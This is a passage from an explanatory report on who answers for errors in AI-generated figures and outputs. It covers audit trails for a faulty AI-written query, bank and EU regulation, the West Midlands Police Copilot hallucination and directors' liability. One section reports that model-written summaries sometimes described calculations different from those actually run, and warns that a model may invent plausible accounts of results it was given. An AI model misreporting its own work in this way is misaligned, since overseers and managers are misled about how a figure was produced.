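  LEFT JOIN invoices i ON i.customer_id = c.id
    AND i.issued >= '2026-07-01' AND i.issued < '2026-10-01'
  WHERE c.status = 'active'
model: name, version, settings and instructions
result:
  total: 400
  customers: 3
  average: 133.33
displayed_text: "Active customers, excluding trials, brought in 133.33 each."
reviewer: finance analyst, who compared the total with the ledger
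decision: sales manager offered discounts to raise spending
```

The definition of an active customer excludes trial plans, but the last line of the code checks only the status, so it counts three customers when the company has two paying ones. A reader can confirm this by running the code on the saved data and listing the customers it counted, which include the trial account, C.

The query returns only the average, so the software has to save the total and the count separately. With those two figures, a reader can see that the count is wrong and the total is correct. According to the reviewer's entry, the error got through because the analyst compared the total with the ledger, and the total was correct.

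Without a snapshot of the data, a wrong figure can appear right when someone checks it later. If account C buys a subscription in November and the database keeps only current plans, even a corrected query will return 133.33 in December. Some databases can show their contents at an earlier time, but often only for a limited period, so a company may have to save a copy of the records behind its more important figures.

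The colleague can reproduce the figure without the model, because the code is in the record. If they gave the model the same request again, it might write a different query, which wouldn't explain the October figure. Once somebody has found the missing filter, they can search for other reports produced with the same model version and instructions.

The record also needs to include the exact text shown on the screen. In this case, the manager read there that the figure excluded trials, and so had no reason to ask. People often copy a figure into an email or slide without its notes, so a short record number printed beside the figure would help someone look up the record later.

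Companies are most likely to omit the last two entries, because the software can't fill them in alone. These entries would have helped at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where outsiders could see which contracts the AI tool had flagged but not what the reviewers had read before cancelling some of those contracts.

### Right answers from wrong calculations

A record can reveal a faulty calculation even when the answer is right. The query above is missing a filter, but with an ordinary join it would still have returned the correct 200, and a test that checked only the answer would have passed it.

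Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, tried to measure how often this happens. They call the record of a calculation a trace, and they list seven criteria for a sound one:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The trace states the measure, filters, joins, period and grouping | It contains only the number 133.33 |
| Executable | It includes a query or program that can run | It contains only an explanation in words |
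| Schema-valid | Every table and column in it exists | It uses a customer's region, but the database stores only the office's region |
| Operator-faithful | The operations match the request | It calculates a sum when the user wanted an average |
| Replayable | Running it again on the same data gives the same result | Nobody recorded which data it used |
| Answer-consistent | The answer follows from the calculation | The query returns region A and the text names region B |
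| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the calculation and its assumptions | The software kept only the final answer |

To meet these criteria, they propose an execution contract, in which the model commits to a calculation before it writes the query. Their sample contract is for finding which region had the highest revenue per active customer, a question close to the manager's. It lists the tables, the column that joins them, the filters for active and non-trial customers, the numerator and the denominator. Software can then check that the query contains each of these. The contract still doesn't specify whether to count active customers who bought nothing that quarter.

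Dutta and Moharir also recommend that the model normally write the contract before it is given any values from the data. Otherwise, it could make up a plausible account of how it reached a result it had already been given. For work that can't be planned without the data, such as looking for outliers, the contract would record what the model had been given and how the plan changed. They didn't test this idea.

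For the experiment, they took 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller official selection of the BIRD test, and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. The model wrote a query directly, or after a summary in ordinary language, or after a contract. A program then compared each query's joins, filters, grouping and other operations with those of the reference query. The main measure was the Correct Answer / Invalid Trace (CAIT) rate:

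CAIT rate = correct answers whose calculation failed the checks ÷ all correct answers

| What the model wrote | Correct answers out of 100 | Of these, failed the checks | CAIT rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summary, then query | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Contract, then query | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

Between 45.8% and 59.1% of the correct answers came from calculations that failed the checks. The intervals are very wide because each rate is based on at most 24 correct answers, and they overlap too much to show whether contracts help.

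These rates are also not a reliable measure of the share of right answers that were lucky. The same calculation can often be written as several queries, and the checking program sometimes fails a legitimate one because it can't establish that it is equivalent to the reference query. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge this and haven't yet separated the real faults from the false alarms. Jin and Zhu also found errors in more than half of the questions in this selection, so a query that was better than the reference could have failed.

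The checks seem to miss errors as well. In the query-only condition, 39 calculations passed, but 30 of them gave answers that didn't match the reference. Across all three conditions, about three-quarters of the calculations that passed (91 of 122) had answers marked wrong. Faulty reference answers may account for some of these, but a pass wasn't good evidence that an answer was right.

The low accuracy of 20% to 24% reflects a deliberately simple set-up and an inexpensive model. The strongest models of December 2026 would do far better, though no comparable measurement exists for them. The experiment shows that an answer can match the expected one even when the recorded calculation differs from the expected calculation. The ordinary join in the revenue example shows the same thing with only three customers.

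When the model wrote a summary first, 83 of its 100 queries ran, but only 67 passed a check that the answer was consistent with both the query and the summary. Some summaries described a different calculation from the query's. A manager who read "trial accounts excluded" in such a summary could be misled. The record should therefore include the code that ran, saved by ordinary software, and not just the model's description of it.

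An office would have no reference query for these checks, so its software could only compare the model's query with the contract the model wrote. If the model left the trial filter out of both, they would match despite the error. The contract would be more useful if someone filled in the definition of an active customer from the company's approved list.

Full records can contain customers' names, salaries or other private details. Dutta and Moharir recommend limiting who can read them and how long the company keeps them, and removing sensitive values where possible. Removing values can prevent the company from rerunning a calculation, which may still work on a snapshot without customer names but wouldn't on one without the plan column.

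### How auditors test a company's own reports

Financial auditors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They often rely on reports from the company they are auditing, such as a list of unpaid invoices. If that list leaves out 40 invoices, an auditor who thoroughly checks 25 of the listed ones will not discover the omission.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American public companies. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test whether that information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. The current version, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, makes clear that these controls can include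 those over the company's information technology.

An auditor has to test accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries in the report and looks for the documents that support them. In the revenue example, the auditor would pick customers from the list of those counted and check their plans, which would lead to account C. To test completeness, the auditor starts with records outside the report, such as delivery records, and checks that each sale appears in the report. The auditor can also read the query, check that the dates are right and compare the total with the ledger.

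The auditor's other option is to test the controls by checking who can change the report's code, whether somebody tests and approves each change, and whether the software prevents changes by anyone else. If those controls work, a report that was right in March is probably still right in June, because its code could not have changed without testing and approval.

Another PCAOB standard, AS 2201, explicitly allows an auditor to rely on an automated control tested in an earlier year without repeating all the specific tests, provided that the control hasn't changed and the company's controls over its software still work. The reasoning is that a computer program isn't subject to human fatigue or carelessness, so it will keep doing what it did before.

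That reasoning fails when a model writes a new query each time. The auditor's test in March does not cover the query run in June, even if the manager typed exactly the same request. Controls over who may change the report's code also help little, because the model writes new code without anyone editing the old code.

Suppose a company uses a newly written query for each monthly report, and each query has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 12 reports in a year are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. If the company reused one saved query instead, an error could affect all 12 reports, but a single good test could find it. With 12 separate queries, the company would learn little about the other 11 by testing one.

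A company can restore an auditor's ability to test its reports in a few ways. For any recurring report, it can approve a query once and rerun it. It can also have ordinary software build each query from approved definitions. The auditor can then test the definitions and the software, and after that check only whether the model picked the right measure and dates. If staff need a new query each time, the company can keep an execution record of every run, and the auditor can rerun the important ones.

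A manager's review can also serve as a control, but the auditor needs evidence of what the manager did. A note that reads "Reviewed by finance" is weak evidence, while "Compared the total with the ledger" is better and also lets the auditor see that nobody checked the number of customers.

These standards apply to audits of public companies' financial statements and internal controls, so they don't cover a sales dashboard that plays no part in either. An internal auditor can still use the method, and running the two tests in opposite directions is worthwhile even for a single chart.

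### A list of the tools that staff have built

None of this is possible for a tool that nobody knows about. An inventory should list the tools in use and, for each one, its owner, its purpose, the data it reads, who uses it and which decisions depend on it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of advice to American bank examiners, adds that a bank may record what a system is not designed to do, what actions it can take, and which circumstances call for human review or for suspending it.

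For the school-trips application, an entry on what the tool isn't designed to do could have warned teachers not to send payment reminders from the faulty "Debtors" screen until somebody fixed it.

Staff can now build tools faster than anyone can list them, so it makes more sense to list the software that produces charts than every chart. An individual chart or application can be added once people use it repeatedly or base a significant decision on it. A company that relies on staff to report their own tools will probably miss many, because most workers in the University of Melbourne's survey had at some point avoided revealing their use of AI. Database log-ins, scheduled jobs and bills from AI providers can help the company find the rest.

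### Grading tools by consequence

Companies can grade tools by the consequences of an error, since checking every tool as if it produced the annual accounts would take far too long. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the American regulator of national banks, explains in its framework for examiners that a simple, rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

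Morrison Foerster lists other factors from the framework that could affect a grade, including whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers, how much the system does alone and how sensitive the data are. A company might use three grades:

| Grade | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A chart that one analyst uses to look for ideas | The analyst reads the definitions on the screen and compares the total with a known figure |
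| Medium | A weekly list of customers who owe money, which staff use to send reminders | A second person tests it on known and boundary cases, the software checks control totals on every run, and the company keeps execution records |
| High | Revenue per active customer in a report to investors, or a tool that recommends which contracts to cancel | An independent person recalculates the result, staff rerun an approved version, the owner retests it after every change, and a named manager approves each use |

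A tool in any of these rows could produce the wrong figure of 133.33. In the first row, the error would waste an analyst's afternoon. In the third, it might lead investors to think that customers were spending a third less than they were.

A tool's build time is a poor guide to its grade. The first version of the Veterans Affairs contract tool took about a day to build, but on this scale it would have been a high-grade tool from the start. Human review before each cancellation lowers the risk, but only if reviewers have the time and information to disagree with the tool's output. The OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster explains it, distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In the first, a person reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it. In the second, a person monitors the system and is able to intervene in practice. For a list of more than 2,000 contracts, the second kind could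 easily mean that nobody reads most of the entries.

Grades also have to change with use. An analyst's chart that was graded low needs a higher grade when somebody pastes it into a presentation for the board. A company could require any figure for the board to carry the number of an execution record, so that a chart without one would be noticed.

### The American guidance for banks

Banks have kept inventories of their calculations and tested them under formal guidance for longer than most companies. For 15 years, the main American document on managing the risks of models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. A "model" here is usually a calculation, such as an estimate of how many borrowers will default, not a language model.

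On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex method that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes this definition as narrower than the 2011 one.

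The definition excludes simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets". It also excludes rule-based software that has no such theory behind it and is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

An AI-written query can fall under both exclusions. The query in the revenue example is simple arithmetic: it adds up invoices and divides by a count. A database will return the same answer each time it runs that query on the same data. The language model that wrote the query is generative AI. Both the query and the model are therefore outside the scope of SR 26-2.

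| Calculation in a bank | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| An employee writes a query for revenue per customer | Outside, as simple arithmetic |
| A language model writes the same query | Outside, because the arithmetic and the language model are both excluded |
| An employee builds a statistical forecast of loan losses | Inside, if it is complex enough to count as a model |
| A language model writes the code for that forecast | The text doesn't address this case directly, but the forecast seems to meet the definition |

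The last row is an interpretation. The guidance defines a model by what the method does and has no exception for code written by AI, so a bank's loss forecast probably stays in scope when a language model writes the code. A regulator could disagree, and a forecast that an agent rebuilds for every request would be harder to classify.

Excluding arithmetic is reasonable when a person writes a formula once and colleagues can check it, but less convincing when software writes thousands of new formulas a month. The 133.33 figure came from simple arithmetic on the wrong customers. The exclusion doesn't free banks to ignore the problem, because the same footnote states that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide which controls it applies to any tool, process or system that the document doesn't cover.

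SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve text states that failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism. According to another footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Some of its principles suit AI-written tools anyway. A bank judges a model's materiality by the model's purpose and by how much the bank's business decisions depend on the output. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. This approach is sensible for the analyst's chart before it reaches the board. Another principle is "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get changes made.

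### What followed in 2026

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the guidance, repeated the exclusions and announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned and noted that such a request imposes no rules and only helps agencies decide whether to act. The agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December.

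The OCC acted on its own first. On 4 November, its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the framework for examiners mentioned above. The American government adopted the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence after an executive order that autumn, and the term also covers ordinary office tools. Because the April guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, the OCC says this framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework therefore comes closest to covering what SR 26-2 left out.

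It has 16 components, including testing, documentation and auditability, and internal audit. Examiners are supposed to look at how AI adds to risks that a bank already manages, such as lending losses or breaches of the law, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. An AI-written query that leaves out some late payments would then be a credit problem. That seems right, because the bank would lose the same money if an employee had written the query.

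The framework sets no enforceable standards, and Morrison Foerster says it doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks either. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Both can be true, because a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. The framework covers only banks that the OCC examines, so the gap remains for banks under the other two agencies.

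The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The footnote doesn't identify the reviewer or describe the review, so it gives readers less information about this document than the short record at the start of this section would.

### Software validation for medical devices

The rules for makers of medical devices are stricter and apply to much simpler software. Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's Quality Management System Regulation has required manufacturers to follow the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires them to validate the software they use in their quality systems before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software or to how staff use it. They must keep records of the validation, and the amount of work should be in proportion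 to the risk.

Validation here means showing that the software does what its users need. Suppose an employee at a company that makes insulin pumps asks a model for a small application that counts complaints by type of fault, and the company uses it to decide which faults to investigate. The bank guidance would exclude the application as simple arithmetic, but the device rule requires validation because of what the company uses it for.

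If a model rewrites that application's code every week, the manufacturer has to consider every week whether to validate it again. Saving one tested version would be much less work.

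## Who answers for a decision based on a wrong output

On 6 November 2025, the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham with none of its supporters in the stadium. A local safety group had advised banning them, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The force then justified the ban in a written report that mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham United, which never took place. The false match came from the output of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

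By the end of August 2026, the chief constable had left the job and the police watchdog was investigating five people. Inspectors and MPs had published much of the evidence, which shows roughly what each person knew as the error passed from one to the next.

### From a Copilot search to Parliament

Guildford (2026), a letter to MPs from the chief constable, Craig Guildford, traces the false match through the force:

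1. On 5 September 2025, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results that day to the "silver" commander, the officer who plans an operation.
2. The silver commander noted them in the operational plan.
3. On 17 September, the intelligence manager presented them at a "gold" meeting, where senior officers set the strategy.
4. On 23 October, the match appeared in a report for Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others advise on the safety of sports events.

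The report gave an opponent, a competition and a date, 9 November 2023, so the claim looked as if it came from a fixture list. Somebody could have exposed the error at any point in those seven weeks by looking up Maccabi's past matches.

The error then led to wrong answers in Parliament. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping", and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, he said that the force did not use AI and blamed a Google search. According to Guildford's letter, the truth only reached the chief constable's office three days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but found that others in the force had known about the AI use by 6 January. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" after MPs had asked about AI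 directly.

The false match can't have persuaded the safety group to advise the ban, because the group gave that advice on 16 October, a week before the written report. According to the chief inspector's preliminary findings, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the police did not mention the match in their spoken briefings on 7 and 16 October. But the two commanders already had the false information when they decided what to recommend. The group's chair also planned to base "a wholly fresh consideration" on the written report, so an accurate report might have led the group to lift the ban.

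### The AI error, the other errors and the bias

The inspectors found eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only one of them to Copilot, so it would be too simple to say that an AI hallucination caused the ban. Most of the other inaccuracies concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found | Origin |
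|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said 1,200 | Guildford called it a "professional assumption" |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | Not established |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing | Not established |

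The figure of 5,000 may have come from a misunderstanding. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that the 5,000 officers they had mentioned in their briefing were for an Israeli national team match in Paris.

The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also started with a Copilot query. The committee says a letter from the gold commander to the safety group on 10 October, six days before the ban, already contained some information from an AI search. AI therefore played a larger part than the inspectors knew in January, but it is unclear how much larger because the committee doesn't specify which claims these were.

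Cooke also found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The force had come to see Maccabi's fans as the main danger, and this affected what it told the safety group and how strongly it argued. It spoke only to the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries. It consulted representatives of the local Jewish community only after it had recommended the ban. The Home Affairs Committee adds that the force played down the danger to Maccabi's fans, despite intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves".

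Banning Copilot would have kept out the West Ham match but would not have fixed any of that. A biased reader is also less likely to check a false claim that supports their view, whether it comes from a model or a colleague. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism motivated the recommendation, and both accepted that the match it concerned was high-risk. It's impossible to know what the safety group would have advised with accurate information.

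### Five people and five sets of allegations

Before the watchdog got involved, hardly anybody accepted responsibility for the decision. The elected commissioner who oversees the police told MPs that "accountability and liability" lay with the safety group. The safety group had relied on the police, whose presentation, in Cooke's view, left it "little or no option". The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the city council was ultimately responsible because it issues the safety certificate for the match. But the committee also called the police the main driver of the decision.

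The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) looks at individuals instead. On 26 August, it announced that it had served notices on Guildford, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026).

| Person | Allegation | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member who researched the match | Took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings | Gross misconduct |
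| Senior officer who led the compiling of the report | Failed to ensure that it was accurate, and may have misrepresented some information | Gross misconduct |
| Guildford | May have had oversight of the report and failed to make sure it received enough scrutiny | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who oversaw the operation | Was not diligent enough, and lacked impartiality towards Maccabi fans | Misconduct |
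| Another senior officer | Fell short in overseeing the report, and lacked balance | Misconduct |

These are allegations and not findings. The IOPC says the notices don't necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow, and it doesn't appear to have announced any outcome by early December 2026.

Only the allegation against the researcher mentions AI. In it, the IOPC alleges two separate failures, using the inaccurate information and not stopping it later. The second matters for offices too, because a person who finds that an old figure was wrong may be the only one who knows where it has gone. The compiler allegedly failed to verify the contents, and Guildford allegedly failed to make sure that somebody had, so the allegations against them would be the same if the false match had come from a badly remembered conversation.

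Guildford had already left his job by then, though that wasn't a finding of misconduct either. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told Parliament in January that she had no confidence in him as chief constable but could not dismiss him, according to westmidlands.news. He then stepped down with almost £60,000, according to *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026).

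### Directors who rely on a figure

A company director can seldom check the figures in a board paper, and the law mostly doesn't expect it. The rules in Delaware matter most in the United States, since nearly 68.2% of the Fortune 500 companies had their legal home there in 2022. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* says that directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on any of the following:

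- the company's own records
- information, opinions, reports or statements that officers, employees or board committees present to the company
- the same from any other person, on matters that the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise, provided that someone chose the person with reasonable care

Suppose the finance chief tells the board that revenue per active customer is 133.33, when the correct figure is 200, and the board approves a costly discount. Directors who believed the finance chief in good faith would probably be protected, whether the figure came from an AI tool or a hand-built spreadsheet. A director who knew that nobody had checked the figure would have a weaker claim to that protection.

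Now suppose a director types the question into a chatbot during the meeting and gets the same 133.33. Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, argues that AI doesn't fit any category in the section, because it isn't an officer, employee, committee or expert who can bear responsibility. A law firm's article on Mondaq similarly concludes that reliance "has to run through the humans who use and validate AI". This is convincing for the second and third categories but less certain for the first, since the section doesn't say that a person must have produced the company's records. A lawyer could argue that a dashboard the company stores and uses every month is such a record, although a one-off chatbot answer hardly would be. Mojica notes that every case so far has involved information from people.

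The hardest case is when a human expert used AI without telling the board. Mojica raises this case but doesn't resolve it. Going by the wording, directors who chose the expert carefully and saw nothing suspicious should be protected. But even a carefully chosen expert can make errors. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that a Delaware law firm had to apologise to the state's business court for AI-generated errors in a filing.

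Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. Lawyers call claims that directors breached this duty Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directors can breach it by failing to set up any system of reporting or control, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Both require bad faith, such as knowingly ignoring warnings, so an honest mistake isn't enough.

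That standard is poorly suited to silent errors. Mojica imagines a company whose AI system is supposed to detect illegal payments but catches only 40% of them. The directors may well escape liability, because they did set up a system and the missed payments gave them no warning to ignore. The same would apply to a dashboard that has been wrong for a year without anyone noticing. If the company runs control totals and the board hears that they keep failing, the directors have a warning and could be liable for ignoring it. To avoid such warnings by having no controls at all would not protect them, because that is the first way to breach the duty.

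As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Whether boards can rely on AI-assisted reports from managers was still the subject of an article on CLS Blue Sky Blog in October.

Oversight claims rarely get to trial, so a ruling could take a long time. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 as perhaps the first involving a public company's director to go to trial. It also records a 2023 decision that let an oversight claim proceed against a McDonald's officer who had led human resources. A finance chief who presents an AI-written figure could therefore face such a claim, and can't simply say that the board is responsible.

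### Customers who receive a wrong answer

Customers have a simpler position, as a small Canadian case showed in 2024. Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, read in a reply from Air Canada's website chatbot that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

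Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

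The decision doesn't bind other courts, the sum was tiny, and the chatbot was much more primitive than the systems of late 2026. The reasoning is still hard to fault, because it treats the chatbot's answer like any other statement the company makes to a customer. On that reasoning, a shop whose generated page promises 20% off would have to honor the discount even if a model wrote the discount code.

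The school-trips application listed families as debtors even though they had already paid. Those families owed nothing, so they didn't need to prove that the software was faulty. Someone who loses money because of another company's internal error usually has a harder task, because they must show that the company owed them a duty and that the error caused the loss. A business client can rely on its contract instead, as the Australian department did when it recovered part of Deloitte's fee.

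### What the vendor and the insurer will pay

A company that has to compensate a customer usually can't recover much of the money from the firm that supplied the model. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) says that a company using a vendor's AI remains legally accountable for outputs "it did not build and cannot fully inspect".

Contracts tend to place much of the responsibility for wrong outputs on the customer. Standard terms for AI services commonly include a warning that outputs can be wrong and an instruction to check them. They also commonly exclude lost profits and limit the vendor's total liability, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for a data agent and loses $2 million because of a wrong revenue figure. Under such a limit, it could recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss, and perhaps nothing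 if the whole loss counts as lost profit.

A reasonable argument for these terms is that the vendor doesn't know what the company means by an active customer, or whether anyone will use the answer to set prices for a whole country. If the vendor had to cover every loss from a wrong answer, it would need to charge far more or refuse business users. The argument is weaker for faults that only the vendor can prevent, such as an unannounced change of model. A large customer could try to negotiate advance notice of such changes, which would at least let it rerun its tests.

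Likewise, a customer who wants to rely on a vendor's advertised claim that its tool makes no silent errors should ask for the contract to include that claim and state what the vendor will pay if it proves false.

Insurance may not cover the loss either. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation, so they would seldom have paid for a bad business decision even without the exclusions. Professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in paid work such as a consultant's report, and directors' and officers' liability policies matter more here. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for these policies that applies to practically any use of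 AI.

A particular policy may not contain an AI exclusion, so a company has to read its own and check the exact wording. An exclusion for claims "arising from" any use of AI might apply to a report whose author used a model only to tidy the footnotes. The company could then lose its cover for an unrelated mistake in the same report, or at least face a long argument with its insurer about what caused the mistake.

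### What European law adds

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive mostly doesn't cover a faulty dashboard. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. According to the directive's introduction, purely economic loss does not by itself trigger liability.

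| Event | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A company offers needless discounts because its dashboard shows 133.33 | No, because the claimant is a company and its loss is purely financial |
| A private investor loses savings because of the same figure | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A wrong calculation in an insulin pump's software injures a patient | Yes, if the product is defective and caused the injury |

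Claims of the first two kinds depend on contracts and on each country's ordinary negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but dropped the proposal in 2025.

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight but not compensation. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

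These duties don't apply to most office tools. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, evaluating employees, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. A weekly sales chart isn't on the list, but a generated application that ranks job applicants probably is, even if someone in human resources made it in an afternoon. That person's employer might then have the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system, as well as those of a user.

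The Act originally set these oversight duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. An employer should therefore check the amended text for the date that applies to its kind of system.

The Act may also affect companies indirectly. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that the Act doesn't regulate boards directly but creates expectations of oversight and traceability that change how far courts should defer to directors. If they are right, a board that can't trace a figure might have trouble defending a decision based on it, even where the Act imposes no duty. Their argument is still a theory about what courts should do.

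### The dispute over named approvers

A common and sensible answer is to require a named person to approve each important output. Somebody has to be available when a customer or an auditor asks why a figure was wrong, and a model can't be held accountable. Le and Kunz's experiments on accountability suggest that people may also check more carefully when they expect to be asked. Boards have a further reason to want a named person on the report, since Delaware's protection for directors seems to depend on a human source.

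The objection to naming an approver is that an organisation can use that person as a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents with automated systems, called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest to a failure can take the blame for it, despite having had little control over the system. Naming an approver could also make errors more likely if everyone else stops checking because they expect the approver to do it.

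The West Midlands case supports both sides. According to Cooke, the most senior level of the force approved the written report, yet it still contained eight inaccuracies. The Home Affairs Committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told Guildford about it. A chief constable can't reasonably look up every football match in a report, so a complaint based only on Guildford's failure to spot a made-up fixture would be unfair.

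But Guildford had the power to ask where the claims came from, and a strong reason to do so after MPs raised the subject of AI on 1 December, five weeks before the second hearing. Guildford also commanded the organisation whose procedures had failed, and a chief is responsible for making sure that checks happen, even if others carry them out. The report had bypassed part of the force's normal intelligence checks, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation wasn't involved in preparing it.

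A single signature at the end is a poor way to assign responsibility, because the signer knows the least about how the document was produced. It makes more sense to hold each person responsible for the checks they could have made. The researcher knew that the match came from Copilot and could have labelled it. The compiler could have asked for a source for each claim. The chief could have refused to approve a report without those sources. The IOPC's allegations divide responsibility in roughly this way, though it is not yet clear whether the evidence supports them.

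Under this arrangement, people may check less when they share the work, as in Le and Kunz's clinic experiment. It works only if each person's task is specific enough that an investigator could later tell whether they did it. "Confirm every past match against a fixture list" is specific enough, unlike "review the report."

### The authority, time and records an approver needs

Someone who approves a decision has real authority only if they can refuse it, delay it and demand the underlying data without first proving that something is wrong. Birmingham's safety group needed to use this power but didn't. On 9 October its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. A week later the group advised the ban. In the Home Affairs Committee's view, the group had so little evidence that it had to request more afterwards. By then the police had a public decision to defend, and their written case contained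 more false claims than their spoken one.

The group was also short of time, since Aston Villa had asked for the meeting to be brought forward. Time is the easiest of the three requirements to calculate and probably the one organisations most often ignore. A manager who has to approve 40 figures a week needs ten hours if a proper check of each takes 15 minutes. The Department of Veterans Affairs would have needed over 1,000 hours to read more than 2,000 flagged contracts at half an hour each, or about six people doing nothing else for the 30 days it had for its review.

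If the hours aren't available, the organisation can require approval for fewer things. It could have the approver check a saved query once instead of 12 new ones a year, or limit approval to the claims the decision depends on. In the police report, the last British fixture mattered less than what Maccabi's fans had done in Amsterdam. The force could have sent that part of its draft to the Dutch police, who later disputed several of the claims when inspectors asked about them.

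An approver needs a record of where each important claim came from, including whether a model produced it, and of who checked it and against what. For a calculated figure, an execution record supplies most of this. For a written briefing, a short list would do. An entry that read "West Ham match: Copilot search, 5 September, not confirmed" would have given everyone who handled the report a reason to look up the match. The list should also include unresolved doubts, so that the approver accepts them knowingly.

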